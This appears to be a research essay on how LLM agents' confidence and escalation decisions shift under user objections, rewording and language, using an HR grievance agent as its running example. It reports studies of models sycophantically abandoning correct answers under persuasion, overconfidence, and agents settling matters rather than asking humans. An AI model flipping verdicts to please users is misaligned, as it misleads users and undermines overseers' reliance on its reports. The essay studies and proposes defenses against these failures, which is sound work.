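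When the adviser's answer was hidden, Gemma had no new information. Its confidence in its first choice was almost exactly right if that choice was also hidden, but 21 points too high if it was visible. Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of runs when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. This difference between visible and hidden answers disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own.

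Telling a model who wrote an argument can also affect whether it keeps a right answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arguments for wrong options. On average, the models abandoned right answers 7 percentage points more often when the prompt said they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If its confidence is 0.80 (odds of four to one) and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3/7, which lowers the confidence to 0.63. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, that would lower it to 0.37 and reverse the verdict. Agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain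 this, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well.

The clearest error came with an adviser who was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma still usually switched to the adviser's answer if its initial confidence was below about 0.77.

In an ordinary chat, the agent's first answer stays visible, so the two errors push its confidence in opposite directions. With opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first choice was 30 points too low when that choice was hidden but 9 points too high when it was visible. An HR agent's confidence might therefore seem about right in a normal conversation but drop too far after an objection if the software has removed its earlier answer to save space. We can't tell from the experiment how strongly an employee's objection would count, because employees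 have no stated accuracy.

### Calibration after an objection

A threshold that an operator tuned on first answers may be wrong for second ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measure this with a separate calibration error for each turn T of a conversation:

ECE@T = Σ_k (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

The formula sorts the n answers given at turn T into groups with similar confidence. For each group k, it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and weights it by the group's size n_k. Perfect calibration gives 0.

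On trivia questions, the error in Llama-3.1-8B's answer probability rose from 6.4% on first answers to 26.4% after one persuasive message, as the model became overconfident. Across three question sets, the answer changed from right to wrong in 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose. A rule that accepts an agent's new verdict because its confidence has risen would have accepted those errors.

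The researchers then trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state. When they trained it to minimise the error over all turns together, the overall error was 8.4%, but the error on second answers was still 21.3%. Training it on each turn separately reduced the second-answer error to 2.3%. An operator who checks calibration only over whole conversations could therefore miss a large error just after an objection. This fix can't be used on most commercial models because it needs access to their internals, but anyone with labelled conversations can calculate the error by turn.

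The studies differ on how objections affect stated confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that persuasion raised the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence from 44% to 58% on trivia questions. Tran tested the same model on questions from the same collection and found that the error fell from 50% to 38%. But stated confidence stayed about 30 points below accuracy on average, so the lower error was not a real improvement. The two studies used different objections and grading methods, either of which could have affected the result.

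It might be possible to correct confidence estimates directly for the user's objection. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) adds the user's suggestion, and how confident the user sounds, to a standard formula that converts raw scores into probabilities. This improved the estimates when the users' confidence was well calibrated, but the results were less conclusive when it wasn't. A dismissed employee has good reason to sound certain, so the confidence the HR agent sees is probably not well calibrated.

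Rewarding a model during training for agreeing with users could make its confidence less well calibrated. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for endorsing wrong answers, with a bonus for sounding certain. On 1,000 exam questions, the retrained model's calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model, a small difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The difference between the retrained model and a version trained on correct trivia answers was 0.005 (p = 0.41).

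The word "collapse" in the title is therefore much stronger than the result. But the experiment doesn't rule out the damage either. It used one model and brief training, and the model had resisted false claims in most of the few examples that Sahoo checked beforehand. The exam questions also contained no user opinions, so the test measured calibration in general, not what happens to confidence after an objection.

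### More messages without more information

An employee may send several messages that add no information, such as "Please, this matters a lot to me". *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such messages affect confidence. Four open models guessed a secret city from a series of clues. At some point the researchers replaced the next clue with the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes", which gave no information about the city.

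P(True) rose by an average of 5.6 points after the empty exchange and 14.1 points after a real clue. In Qwen2.5-72B, it rose by 14.6 points after the empty exchange. But in a similar game with yes/no clues, P(True) usually fell after an empty exchange, so the direction of the change depends on the format. Stated confidence was erratic, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell by 9 points after a real clue.

The researchers propose instead asking the model whether the information so far is enough to show that the answer is the only correct one, a measure they call P(Sufficient). In Llama-3.1-70B, this score fell from 14 to 3 after an empty exchange and rose to 28 after a real clue. But in Qwen2.5-72B it fell by about the same amount after either kind of exchange, so it isn't dependable in every model. The question suits rule conflicts well because an agent may have a good guess about the grievance even when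 the two regulations don't settle it.

P(Sufficient) also depended heavily on layout. When a single summary replaced the step-by-step clues in the yes/no game, Qwen2.5-7B's score dropped from 63 to 13, although accuracy hardly changed on average. If an agent summarises a long exchange before deciding, the summary alone could push its score across a threshold.

### When confidence falls before a flip

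A drop in a model's confidence score could be useful if it predicted that the model was about to change its verdict. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, looked for this pattern in six models. The models answered yes/no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then received up to four messages meant to persuade them of the wrong answer. After each message, a separate prompt checked the model's current answer without adding anything to the conversation.

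In one version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. In conversations where the model eventually changed its answer, confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell with each message until the change. Lower starting confidence was associated with an earlier change. Confidence stayed high in conversations where the model kept its answer. In principle, an operator could escalate when the score drops between messages, without waiting for it to cross a fixed threshold.

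Some changes come without this warning. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes after the first persuasive message, too early for a gradual decline to appear. A decline can also be a false alarm. In Tran's conversations, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 10 points even when the user agreed with it.

Asking models to state their confidence also made them less steady on average in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Huang and colleagues had expected it to make models hold their positions more firmly, as it can with people. The count alone is weak evidence, since 18 coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. But some of the changes were very large. Without any special persuasion strategy, Qwen2.5-7B's resistance on the hate-speech questions fell from 61% to 5%. Qwen2.5-72B became less steady under every strategy on every question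 set.

Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B mostly showed the opposite effect. On the general-knowledge questions, asking for confidence raised Mistral's resistance to ordinary persuasion by 36 points. An operator can't tell in advance which effect a given agent will show. None of the six models was a frontier model even when the study appeared.

If a trigger relies on the model's stated confidence, asking for that confidence can therefore change the verdict the trigger is supposed to check. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring uncertainty separately from the model's replies. The HR agent's software could copy the conversation, ask for a confidence score in the copy, and then discard the copy, so that neither the question nor the score appears when the employee writes again. The study didn't test whether this would restore the model's steadiness.

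## How does a shift in confidence change which cases reach a human?

If an objection lowers an agent's confidence from 0.78 to 0.66, the drop affects the employee only if the threshold lies between those two numbers. The thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 in the earlier examples were arbitrary. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the best threshold from two costs, and their derivation can also be used to calculate how much harm a shift in confidence does.

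### Where the threshold should be

Let H be the cost of escalating a case, which is mostly the reviewer's time, and E the cost of acting on a wrong verdict. Acting on a right verdict costs nothing. If the agent's verdict has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. Escalating is cheaper when H is less than that, which happens when p is below

τ* = 1 − H / E

Suppose HR needs 15 minutes to answer a grievance question and an hour to correct a wrong answer. An error then takes four times as much of HR's time as an escalation, so the best confidence threshold is 0.75. If an error took twenty times as much time as an escalation, the best threshold would be 0.95.

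*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces the rule to Chow (1970) and points out that the exact probability matters only near the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, a classifier does the same thing at 0.88 as at 0.96. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to content moderation, where the cost of a review is the time it takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate.

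The formula assumes that the human is always right. That is true by definition if "correct" means what HR would decide, but HR can be wrong if "correct" means the best reading of the regulations. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, models an agent that hands work to a stronger but fallible model. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold for a finished answer becomes q − H/E. If HR is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.65. Shaikh assumes that q is the same for every case, which is doubtful for rule conflicts because cases that confuse the agent will often confuse HR too.

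The formula also assigns the same cost to every error. A wrong "yes" to the dismissed employee wastes an hour of HR's time, while a wrong "no" may stop the employee from filing a grievance they were entitled to file. An employee who believes the wrong "no" won't complain about it, so HR could easily set E too low. The examples below keep the ratio at four and the threshold at 0.75.

### What a constant bias does

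If the agent's confidence is always 0.10 too high, it escalates when p + 0.10 is below 0.75, so its effective threshold is 0.65. More generally, a bias of μ moves the effective threshold to τ* − μ.

Ten points of overconfidence change the treatment only of cases in which the verdict has a 65% to 75% chance of being right. At 70%, acting has an expected loss of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 units, where one unit is the loss from an escalation, so the agent should have escalated, but acting adds only 0.2 units of loss. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, ten points of overconfidence add an average loss of 0.04 units per case, and twenty points add 0.16, four times as much. Underconfidence of the same size adds the same average loss through unnecessary escalations.

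An operator who knows about a constant bias can cancel it by raising the threshold to 0.85. Biases that differ between cases are harder to fix. With a threshold of 0.75, a model with GPT-5-mini's inferred errors would escalate every case in the group where its estimate was 38 points too low, but act on any case with a true probability above 48% in the group where its estimate was 27 points too high. Shaikh proves that the calibration error in an escalation rule's probabilities limits the rule's extra loss, and concludes that improving the probabilities matters more than refining the rule.

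Wording creates another bias of this kind, which differs between employees who have the same case.

### When the score changes and the verdict doesn't

The numbers in this example are an illustration. Suppose the HR agent tells the dismissed employee "no" under every equivalent wording, with an average confidence of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.087, the spread Xia and colleagues found when they reworded the confidence question. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of wordings that escalate is

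Φ((0.75 − 0.80) / 0.087) = Φ(−0.57) ≈ 28%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If an objection without any new information lowers the average to 0.70, the share rises to 72%.

The table repeats the calculation for other averages. The last column uses a standard deviation of 0.014, roughly what Xia and colleagues found when they reworded only the request for an answer.

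| Average confidence | Wordings that escalate, spread of 0.087 | Wordings that escalate, spread of 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 96% | 100% |

With the smaller spread, nearly all employees with this case get the same treatment, but an objection that lowers the score by ten points changes that treatment for nearly everyone who objects. A small spread therefore means that chance differences in phrasing rarely change how an employee is treated, but a shift in the average still can.

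Real scores may not follow a bell curve. If the model gives only round numbers, with 0.70 for half the wordings and 0.90 for the other half, the average is still 0.80, but half the wordings lead to escalation.

This instability costs the operator little. If the "no" has an 80% chance of being right, acting has an expected cost of 0.8 units and escalating costs 1, so each unnecessary escalation wastes 0.2 units. Averaged over all wordings, the waste rises from about 0.06 units per case before the objection to 0.14 after it. Near the threshold the two options cost almost the same, so an operator who monitors only total costs would hardly notice that the agent was treating identical cases differently.

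### When the verdict changes and the score doesn't

In a second illustration, the agent answers "no" under 70% of equivalent wordings and "yes" under the other 30%, always with a confidence of 0.90, so the trigger never fires. At most 70% of the verdicts can be right, which means acting loses an average of at least 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 units, compared with 1 for escalating. If "yes" is right, the average loss from acting is 2.8 units. A confidence of 0.90 implies an average loss of only 0.4 units.

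The agent is overconfident by at least 20 points on this case, so its effective threshold is 0.55 or lower. The operator can't easily see this, because the log contains only confident answers. In the first example, the extra cases at least appear in HR's queue.

Escalating costs less whenever the less common verdict's share of wordings exceeds H/E. This threshold is 25% when E is four times H and 5% when E is twenty times H, so a fairly low flip rate can justify escalation when mistakes are expensive.

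Splits as wide as 70 to 30 are probably uncommon in the best current models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded phrases in medical cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions differed from the model's usual one, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 3% for reruns of the same prompt. Some cases could still split widely, because a 9% average could mean either that every case splits 91 to 9 or that 30% of cases split 70 to 30 and the rest never change.

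### When the model decides for itself

In both examples, software compares a score with a threshold. Many agents instead decide when to ask a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on that decision. The cases came from records of human choices, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. The prompt included a statistic about similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

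Because the statistic gave the model a prediction's likely accuracy, the researchers could plot escalation against accuracy. They fitted a straight line for each model and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of this table shows how many times worse an error would have to be than an escalation for that threshold to be the best one, calculated by applying the cost formula in reverse.

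| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. The line is only a summary, because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. The prompt didn't specify any costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would send far fewer cases to HR without changing any rule.

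A model's own threshold for declining to answer can also be imprecise. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when told to avoid errors but given no numerical threshold, declined half the time at a calibrated confidence of about 77%. A ten-point increase in confidence lowered its chance of declining by only about 12 points. A case near that confidence level therefore has a roughly even chance of reaching a human.

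DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the statistic and inferred each model's belief about its accuracy from how often it escalated. The inferred belief was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a group of cases (66%). This method assumes that removing the statistic changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, but a model might also escalate more because it has less information.

Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident, with an inferred belief that averaged 97%, well above its real accuracy, yet it was one of the two models with the strongest tendency to escalate. An operator would therefore have to measure both a model's belief and its threshold for escalating to predict which cases reach a human.

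### Telling the model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried the obvious fix, which is to tell the model the costs. They told two models, with and without extended reasoning, that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice at that ratio.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
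| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows where the models were given the costs, because they could not have known the right threshold without them. Reasoning added 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Even with reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the higher-cost choice in about one case in eight.

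Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The model then made the right choice 100% of the time in nearly every test, including on a type of decision it had not been trained on, and its lowest score was 98.3%.

But the prompt still supplied the model's accuracy. Without it, the model followed the same steps with an invented figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice about 84% of the time. That score overstates the model's judgment, because the test included errors rated up to 50 times as bad as an escalation, and at such ratios escalating is right for almost any plausible accuracy. At a ratio of four, where the right choice depends on the accuracy estimate, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The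 HR agent also has no statistic on how often its reading of Regulations 10.206 and 10.213 is right.

Results are also discouraging when tests state a penalty but no accuracy. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even on a very hard exam, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference. When the researchers later applied the right cutoff to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on that exam, so the confidence scores contained useful information that the models weren't acting on. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) similarly reports that 11 frontier models almost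 never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

The wording of the option to abstain can affect abstention far more than the confidence threshold for answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct. Supplying the accuracy, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did, is apparently not enough to make small models follow the threshold without special training.

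Moon's results suggest testing an agent's escalation threshold by changing it and checking whether the escalation rate changes accordingly, because frequent escalation alone doesn't show an operator that the threshold works.

Models respond to instructions that change how much freedom they have. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested 16 models as shopping agents, with instructions that ranged from buying only when certain to buying the best match. When everything about a product was favourable, the agents went ahead 34% of the time under the most cautious instruction and 97% under the most permissive. Those instructions mean different things, so the agents should treat them differently. Changing the instruction affected the agents' behaviour 3.8 times as much as editing irrelevant details did.

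However, the agents rarely asked the user. In one comparison, they requested confirmation in 4% of cases, while people playing the customer wanted to be asked in 50%. The agents mostly bought the product or declined to. Declining also settles the matter without a human, though it may look cautious, as when the HR agent tells an employee "no".

### Same case, different treatment

When two employees have the same grievance and only one reaches a human, it isn't obvious which is worse off. The employee who reaches a human has to wait but can explain the misapplied regulation to a person, while the other gets an immediate "no" and may never learn that a colleague got a hearing. If the agent would have said "yes", the employee who had to wait would have more reason to complain.

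In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured this kind of inequality in complaints about banks. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, meant to sound like people who differed in age, location, education and social class. Three systems then decided whether the bank should pay compensation. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about payment 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

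GPT-5-mini's 6.3% disagreement rate is larger than it sounds, because the model awarded money in only about 11% of cases. If it had awarded money at random in the same share of cases, two versions of a complaint would have received different decisions about 20% of the time. For 23% of complaints, at least one of the 36 styles led to a different payment decision from the others.

Some rewrites changed a fact by mistake. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of them, the other in 11.7%. But when Priest excluded the flagged versions, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still disagreed 94% as often as before.

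Most of the inequality in Priest's data came from chance affecting individuals rather than from disadvantage to a group. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-class styles got slightly more generous decisions, but the share that led to payment differed by less than half a percentage point in every comparison. Priest also simulated referring the 20% most uncertain cases to a human and found no significant difference in referral rates between styles. The styles were machine-written imitations, though, so real differences between groups could be larger.

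Changing the language has a clearer effect. *XDecideBench* (2026) fitted thresholds on English so that about 5% of accepted decisions would be wrong, then used them in other languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French. On a second test, errors stayed near the target but the models accepted fewer decisions. One model accepted 46.8% of decisions in English and 10.8% in Swahili. A threshold fitted on English can therefore give speakers of other languages more wrong answers on one task and send more of their cases to a human on another.

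Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't remove the gap in how many requests a model can handle. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could handle 80% of English requests with at most 5% errors, 14 points more than in the average language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) found a much larger gap in seven open models on exam questions in 16 African languages. To make no more errors than in English, the models could answer only 7.6% of the questions. Weak confidence scores are only part of the reason, because the models were also less accurate in those languages. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns more generally that abstaining on uncertain cases can widen gaps between groups, because uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups with little data.

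Arbitrary decisions also do more harm when people have nowhere else to go, a point *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) makes about models in general. A loan applicant who gets an unlucky answer can try another bank, but an employee has only one HR department. The dismissed employee is in a particularly weak position because someone without permanent status can't appeal beyond the informal stage.

### Asking again

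An employee who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question and ask again. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as feeling misunderstood, but rephrasing also gives anyone with a stake in the answer several chances to get the one they want.

In the first illustration, each wording had a 28% chance of reaching a human. If attempts are independent, at least one of three wordings reaches a human 63% of the time. In the second illustration, if the correct answer is "no", the agent is wrong in 30% of single attempts, but under the same assumption 66% of employees who try three wordings get at least one "yes" they can quote. A test that asks each question once would miss this. The true figures for three attempts are probably lower, because a person's second wording usually resembles the first, so the attempts are not fully independent.

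Retrying also favours people who have time, write easily or suspect that wording matters. Priest notes that complainants who know that wording matters could present their cases better, which might reduce the advantage of good writers. Priest adds that companies could also use this knowledge to tune a system in their own favour. In the grievance case, the employee's manager could rephrase the question until the agent answers "no".

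An HR officer who hears the same question for the third time will probably recognise it, but an agent that starts each conversation afresh won't unless its software connects the requests. Few people ask again after getting the answer they wanted, so the mistakes that remain after repeated asking will tend to favour the person who kept asking.

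## Which designs make escalation depend less on wording?

If an employee can change the answer by rephrasing a question, the verdict depends on wording. The agent's software can check for this before it answers by rephrasing the question and seeing whether the verdict changes. An operator can also address the cause by changing what the model reads, how the rules are written, or how the model is trained.

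### Asking in several wordings

Suppose the operator prepares two phrasings of the grievance question, two orders for Regulations 10.206 and 10.213, and two orders for the options "allowed" and "not allowed", which combine into eight versions of the prompt. The software runs all eight, acts if at least seven give the same verdict, and otherwise escalates to a human. A model that always picks the first option would give four verdicts each way, as would one that always follows the regulation listed first, so the software would escalate in both cases.

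If each version independently gives "no" with probability p, the chance of escalation is

1 − [p⁸ + 8p⁷(1 − p)] − [(1 − p)⁸ + 8(1 − p)⁷p]

A case that splits 70 to 30 between "no" and "yes" then escalates about 74% of the time, and one that splits 98 to 2 escalates about 1% of the time. With a single wording, 30% of employees with the 70-to-30 case would get "yes". With eight wordings, about 26% get "no", 0.1% get "yes" and the rest reach a human. Contradictory verdicts become very rare, although some employees still get an instant answer while others wait.

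But the model's errors on different versions aren't independent, because the versions share most of their words and the same model reads them all. The table compares independent versions with two groups of four, where the model gives the same verdict on every version in a group.

| Share of wordings that give "no" | Escalation, eight independent versions | Escalation, two independent groups | Escalation, all eight always agree |
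|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 74% | 42% | 0% |
| 90% | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| 98% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

An operator should therefore make the versions as different as the facts allow and measure the escalation rate on old cases instead of trusting the formula.

The last column also describes a shared error. If the agent has retrieved Regulation 10.206 but not 10.213, all eight versions produce "no" because they rely on the same incomplete text, and nothing is escalated. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model can consistently repeat a memorised misconception, so its agreement with itself is weaker evidence than agreement with a good external record.

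Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such errors in small models. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how much the meanings varied. Qwen3-4B gave answers with the same meaning every time to many trivia questions, and some of those answers were wrong. Adding a classifier trained to predict whether the model would be right generally improved the decision to abstain, but the classifier needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals. The experiment repeated each prompt without rewording it, but comparing paraphrases would also miss an error that every paraphrase produces.

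Paraphrasing a question helps predict wrong answers better than repeating it. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, had GPT-3.5 answer 1,000 trivia questions, either six times in one phrasing or once in each of six phrasings. They used the spread of the answers to predict which were wrong. The AUROC was 0.79 for the repeats and 0.85 for the paraphrases, and even twelve repeats reached about 0.84. On a second set of questions the gain was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.70. These are old models and factual questions, so the size of the gain may not carry over to rule conflicts. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses a voting rule much like the one above, rejecting an answer when too few of five paraphrases agree.

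A second, different model can catch some of the errors that one model makes however the question is worded. Combining disagreement between models with disagreement among one model's own answers improved abstention in nearly all the tests in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). Two models can still share a mistake, particularly if both read the same incomplete text.

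Eight prompts cost about eight times as much as one. A cheaper alternative is to ask for several estimates in a single reply, which Jhang (2026) tested in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In one example, a model estimated a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five numbers look like a spread around one answer, and Jhang notes that estimates from one reply aren't independent.

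Asking for weights also did some harm. It raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for unweighted estimates, and it widened the gap between differently framed versions of a problem by 3.88 points. Using the weights in the average rather than ignoring them changed each figure by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself caused the harm.

The larger burden of using separate prompts may be checking that they mean the same thing. The regulations and the question stay fixed, so a person can check their different wordings once. But the employee's account is new each time, and a careless paraphrase might change "dismissed" to "laid off".

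### Keeping the user's opinion out

If the employee writes "I'm sure 10.213 covers me" and the software copies that sentence into all eight versions, agreement between them doesn't show whether the sentence influenced the verdicts. The software could instead extract the facts into a fixed form: employment status, whether an evaluation took place, what HR did, and what the employee wants. The model that reaches the verdict would read the form and the regulations but not the original message.

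Withholding the opinion is different from telling the model to ignore it. Hwang and colleagues found that instructing small models to be objective raised their flip rates. Christian and Mazor (2026) tried withholding the opinion instead, which they call self-blinding. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) describes this as having a fresh copy of the model evaluate the decision before it sees the context that might bias it.

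Extraction is the weak point, because whoever fills in the form has to read the message. A model might record "objects to dismissal" when the employee was objecting to a misapplied regulation, and every later step would then be based on the wrong objection. The software can show the employee the completed form and ask for corrections, which adds a step but lets the employee mention the missing evaluation.

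A form can't keep out a reply that arrives after the verdict. For that, Bui has the agent write a private record before it reads the user's next message. The record lists the agent's main claims, its confidence in each and the checks that support them. What the agent does next depends on the record and the reply:

| Recorded confidence | Vague objection | Specific objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the claim and ask what is wrong | Check the objection, then revise if it holds up |
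| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before changing anything | Correct the claim in question |

Under this scheme, the HR agent would respond to "That can't be right" by asking which rule or fact it got wrong, and to "The boards amended 10.213 in June" by looking up the text.

Bui tested the method on five of Google's Gemini models. In one experiment, the models judged whether code met a list of requirements, and a simulated user then complained without naming a fault. The complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments without a record and 0.02%, or one in 6,130, with one.

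A second experiment used 20 finished reports and calculations, 15 of them sound and five flawed. Users wrongly criticized the sound ones and gave valid corrections to the flawed ones.

| Outcome, all five models | No record | Record written after the complaint | Record written before the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work spoiled | 54.7% | 45.3% | 12.0% |
| Flawed work fixed | 96% | 96% | 92% |
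| Work that passed in the end | 58% | 65% | 89% |

The same record helped much less when the agent wrote it after reading the complaint, so most of the benefit comes from writing it beforehand. The gain came from the weaker models, though. The strongest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled no sound work without a record but spoiled one piece in 15 with one.

The comparison with rule conflicts is imperfect. Code has tests that pass or fail, but an agent's reading of two regulations has no such check. When Bui asked for supporting evidence on questions where the models had no tools, the models often wrote filler such as "checked manually". A record also makes the first verdict harder to change, even when it is wrong. On a set of financial questions, smaller models kept their wrong first calculations even after a helpful hint.

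The HR agent also has only one yes/no answer to defend. On multiple-choice questions, Bui found that a simple instruction to stand firm unless there was new evidence prevented nearly all mistaken reversals. More forceful instructions made models reject valid hints too. With the record, models balanced these two errors better.

When escalation depends on a confidence threshold, the software can also use the record to compare that threshold with the confidence recorded before the user objected, so a complaint without new facts can't move the score across it. New facts should reopen the case and produce a new record. In long conversations, however, later records sometimes included a mistaken complaint as though the agent had verified it.

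### Making the rules less ambiguous

Every design so far leaves the rules as they are. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested two remedies from American law. One is to rewrite vague rules, as legislatures and agencies do. The other is to interpret rules using canons, the standard maxims that courts follow when reading a text. The researchers adapted their rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. For each of 5,000 real chatbot conversations, the question was whether the chatbot's response complied with a given rule.

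Five open models first applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one dissented on more than 85%. Under either of those two rules, an operator who escalated whenever any of the five models dissented would have to send nearly every conversation to a human.

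The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, the same kind of measure that the Reddit experiment used for repeated runs. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly between two judgments.

He and colleagues tested canons on the five most disputed rules by giving all five models the same instruction for how to read them. One instruction was to read the text narrowly, another was to read it broadly based on its purpose, and ten more came from specific canons. For every rule, disagreement was the highest or close to the highest without any instruction. But the instructions that helped differed between rules, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

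A canon of interpretation may not settle the grievance case, because "the specific rule beats the general one" can support either regulation. He et al. also mention a canon under which two truly contradictory provisions, if adopted together, both lose their effect, which would leave the HR agent with no rule to apply.

In the rewriting experiment, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, simulated 12 readers by judging each conversation under the same 12 reading instructions. Given conversations on which these readers had disagreed, a smaller model proposed new versions of the rule. In one method, the software kept the version that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process. In the other, reinforcement learning trained the smaller model to reduce disagreement while staying close to the original text. The table paraphrases the five rules and gives the average disagreement on the 5,000 conversations,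 none of which the researchers had used to write the revisions.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
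| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter among 12 readers gives a disagreement of 0.41, so disagreement on the fourth rule fell from the equivalent of one dissenter in every conversation to one in about every twelfth.

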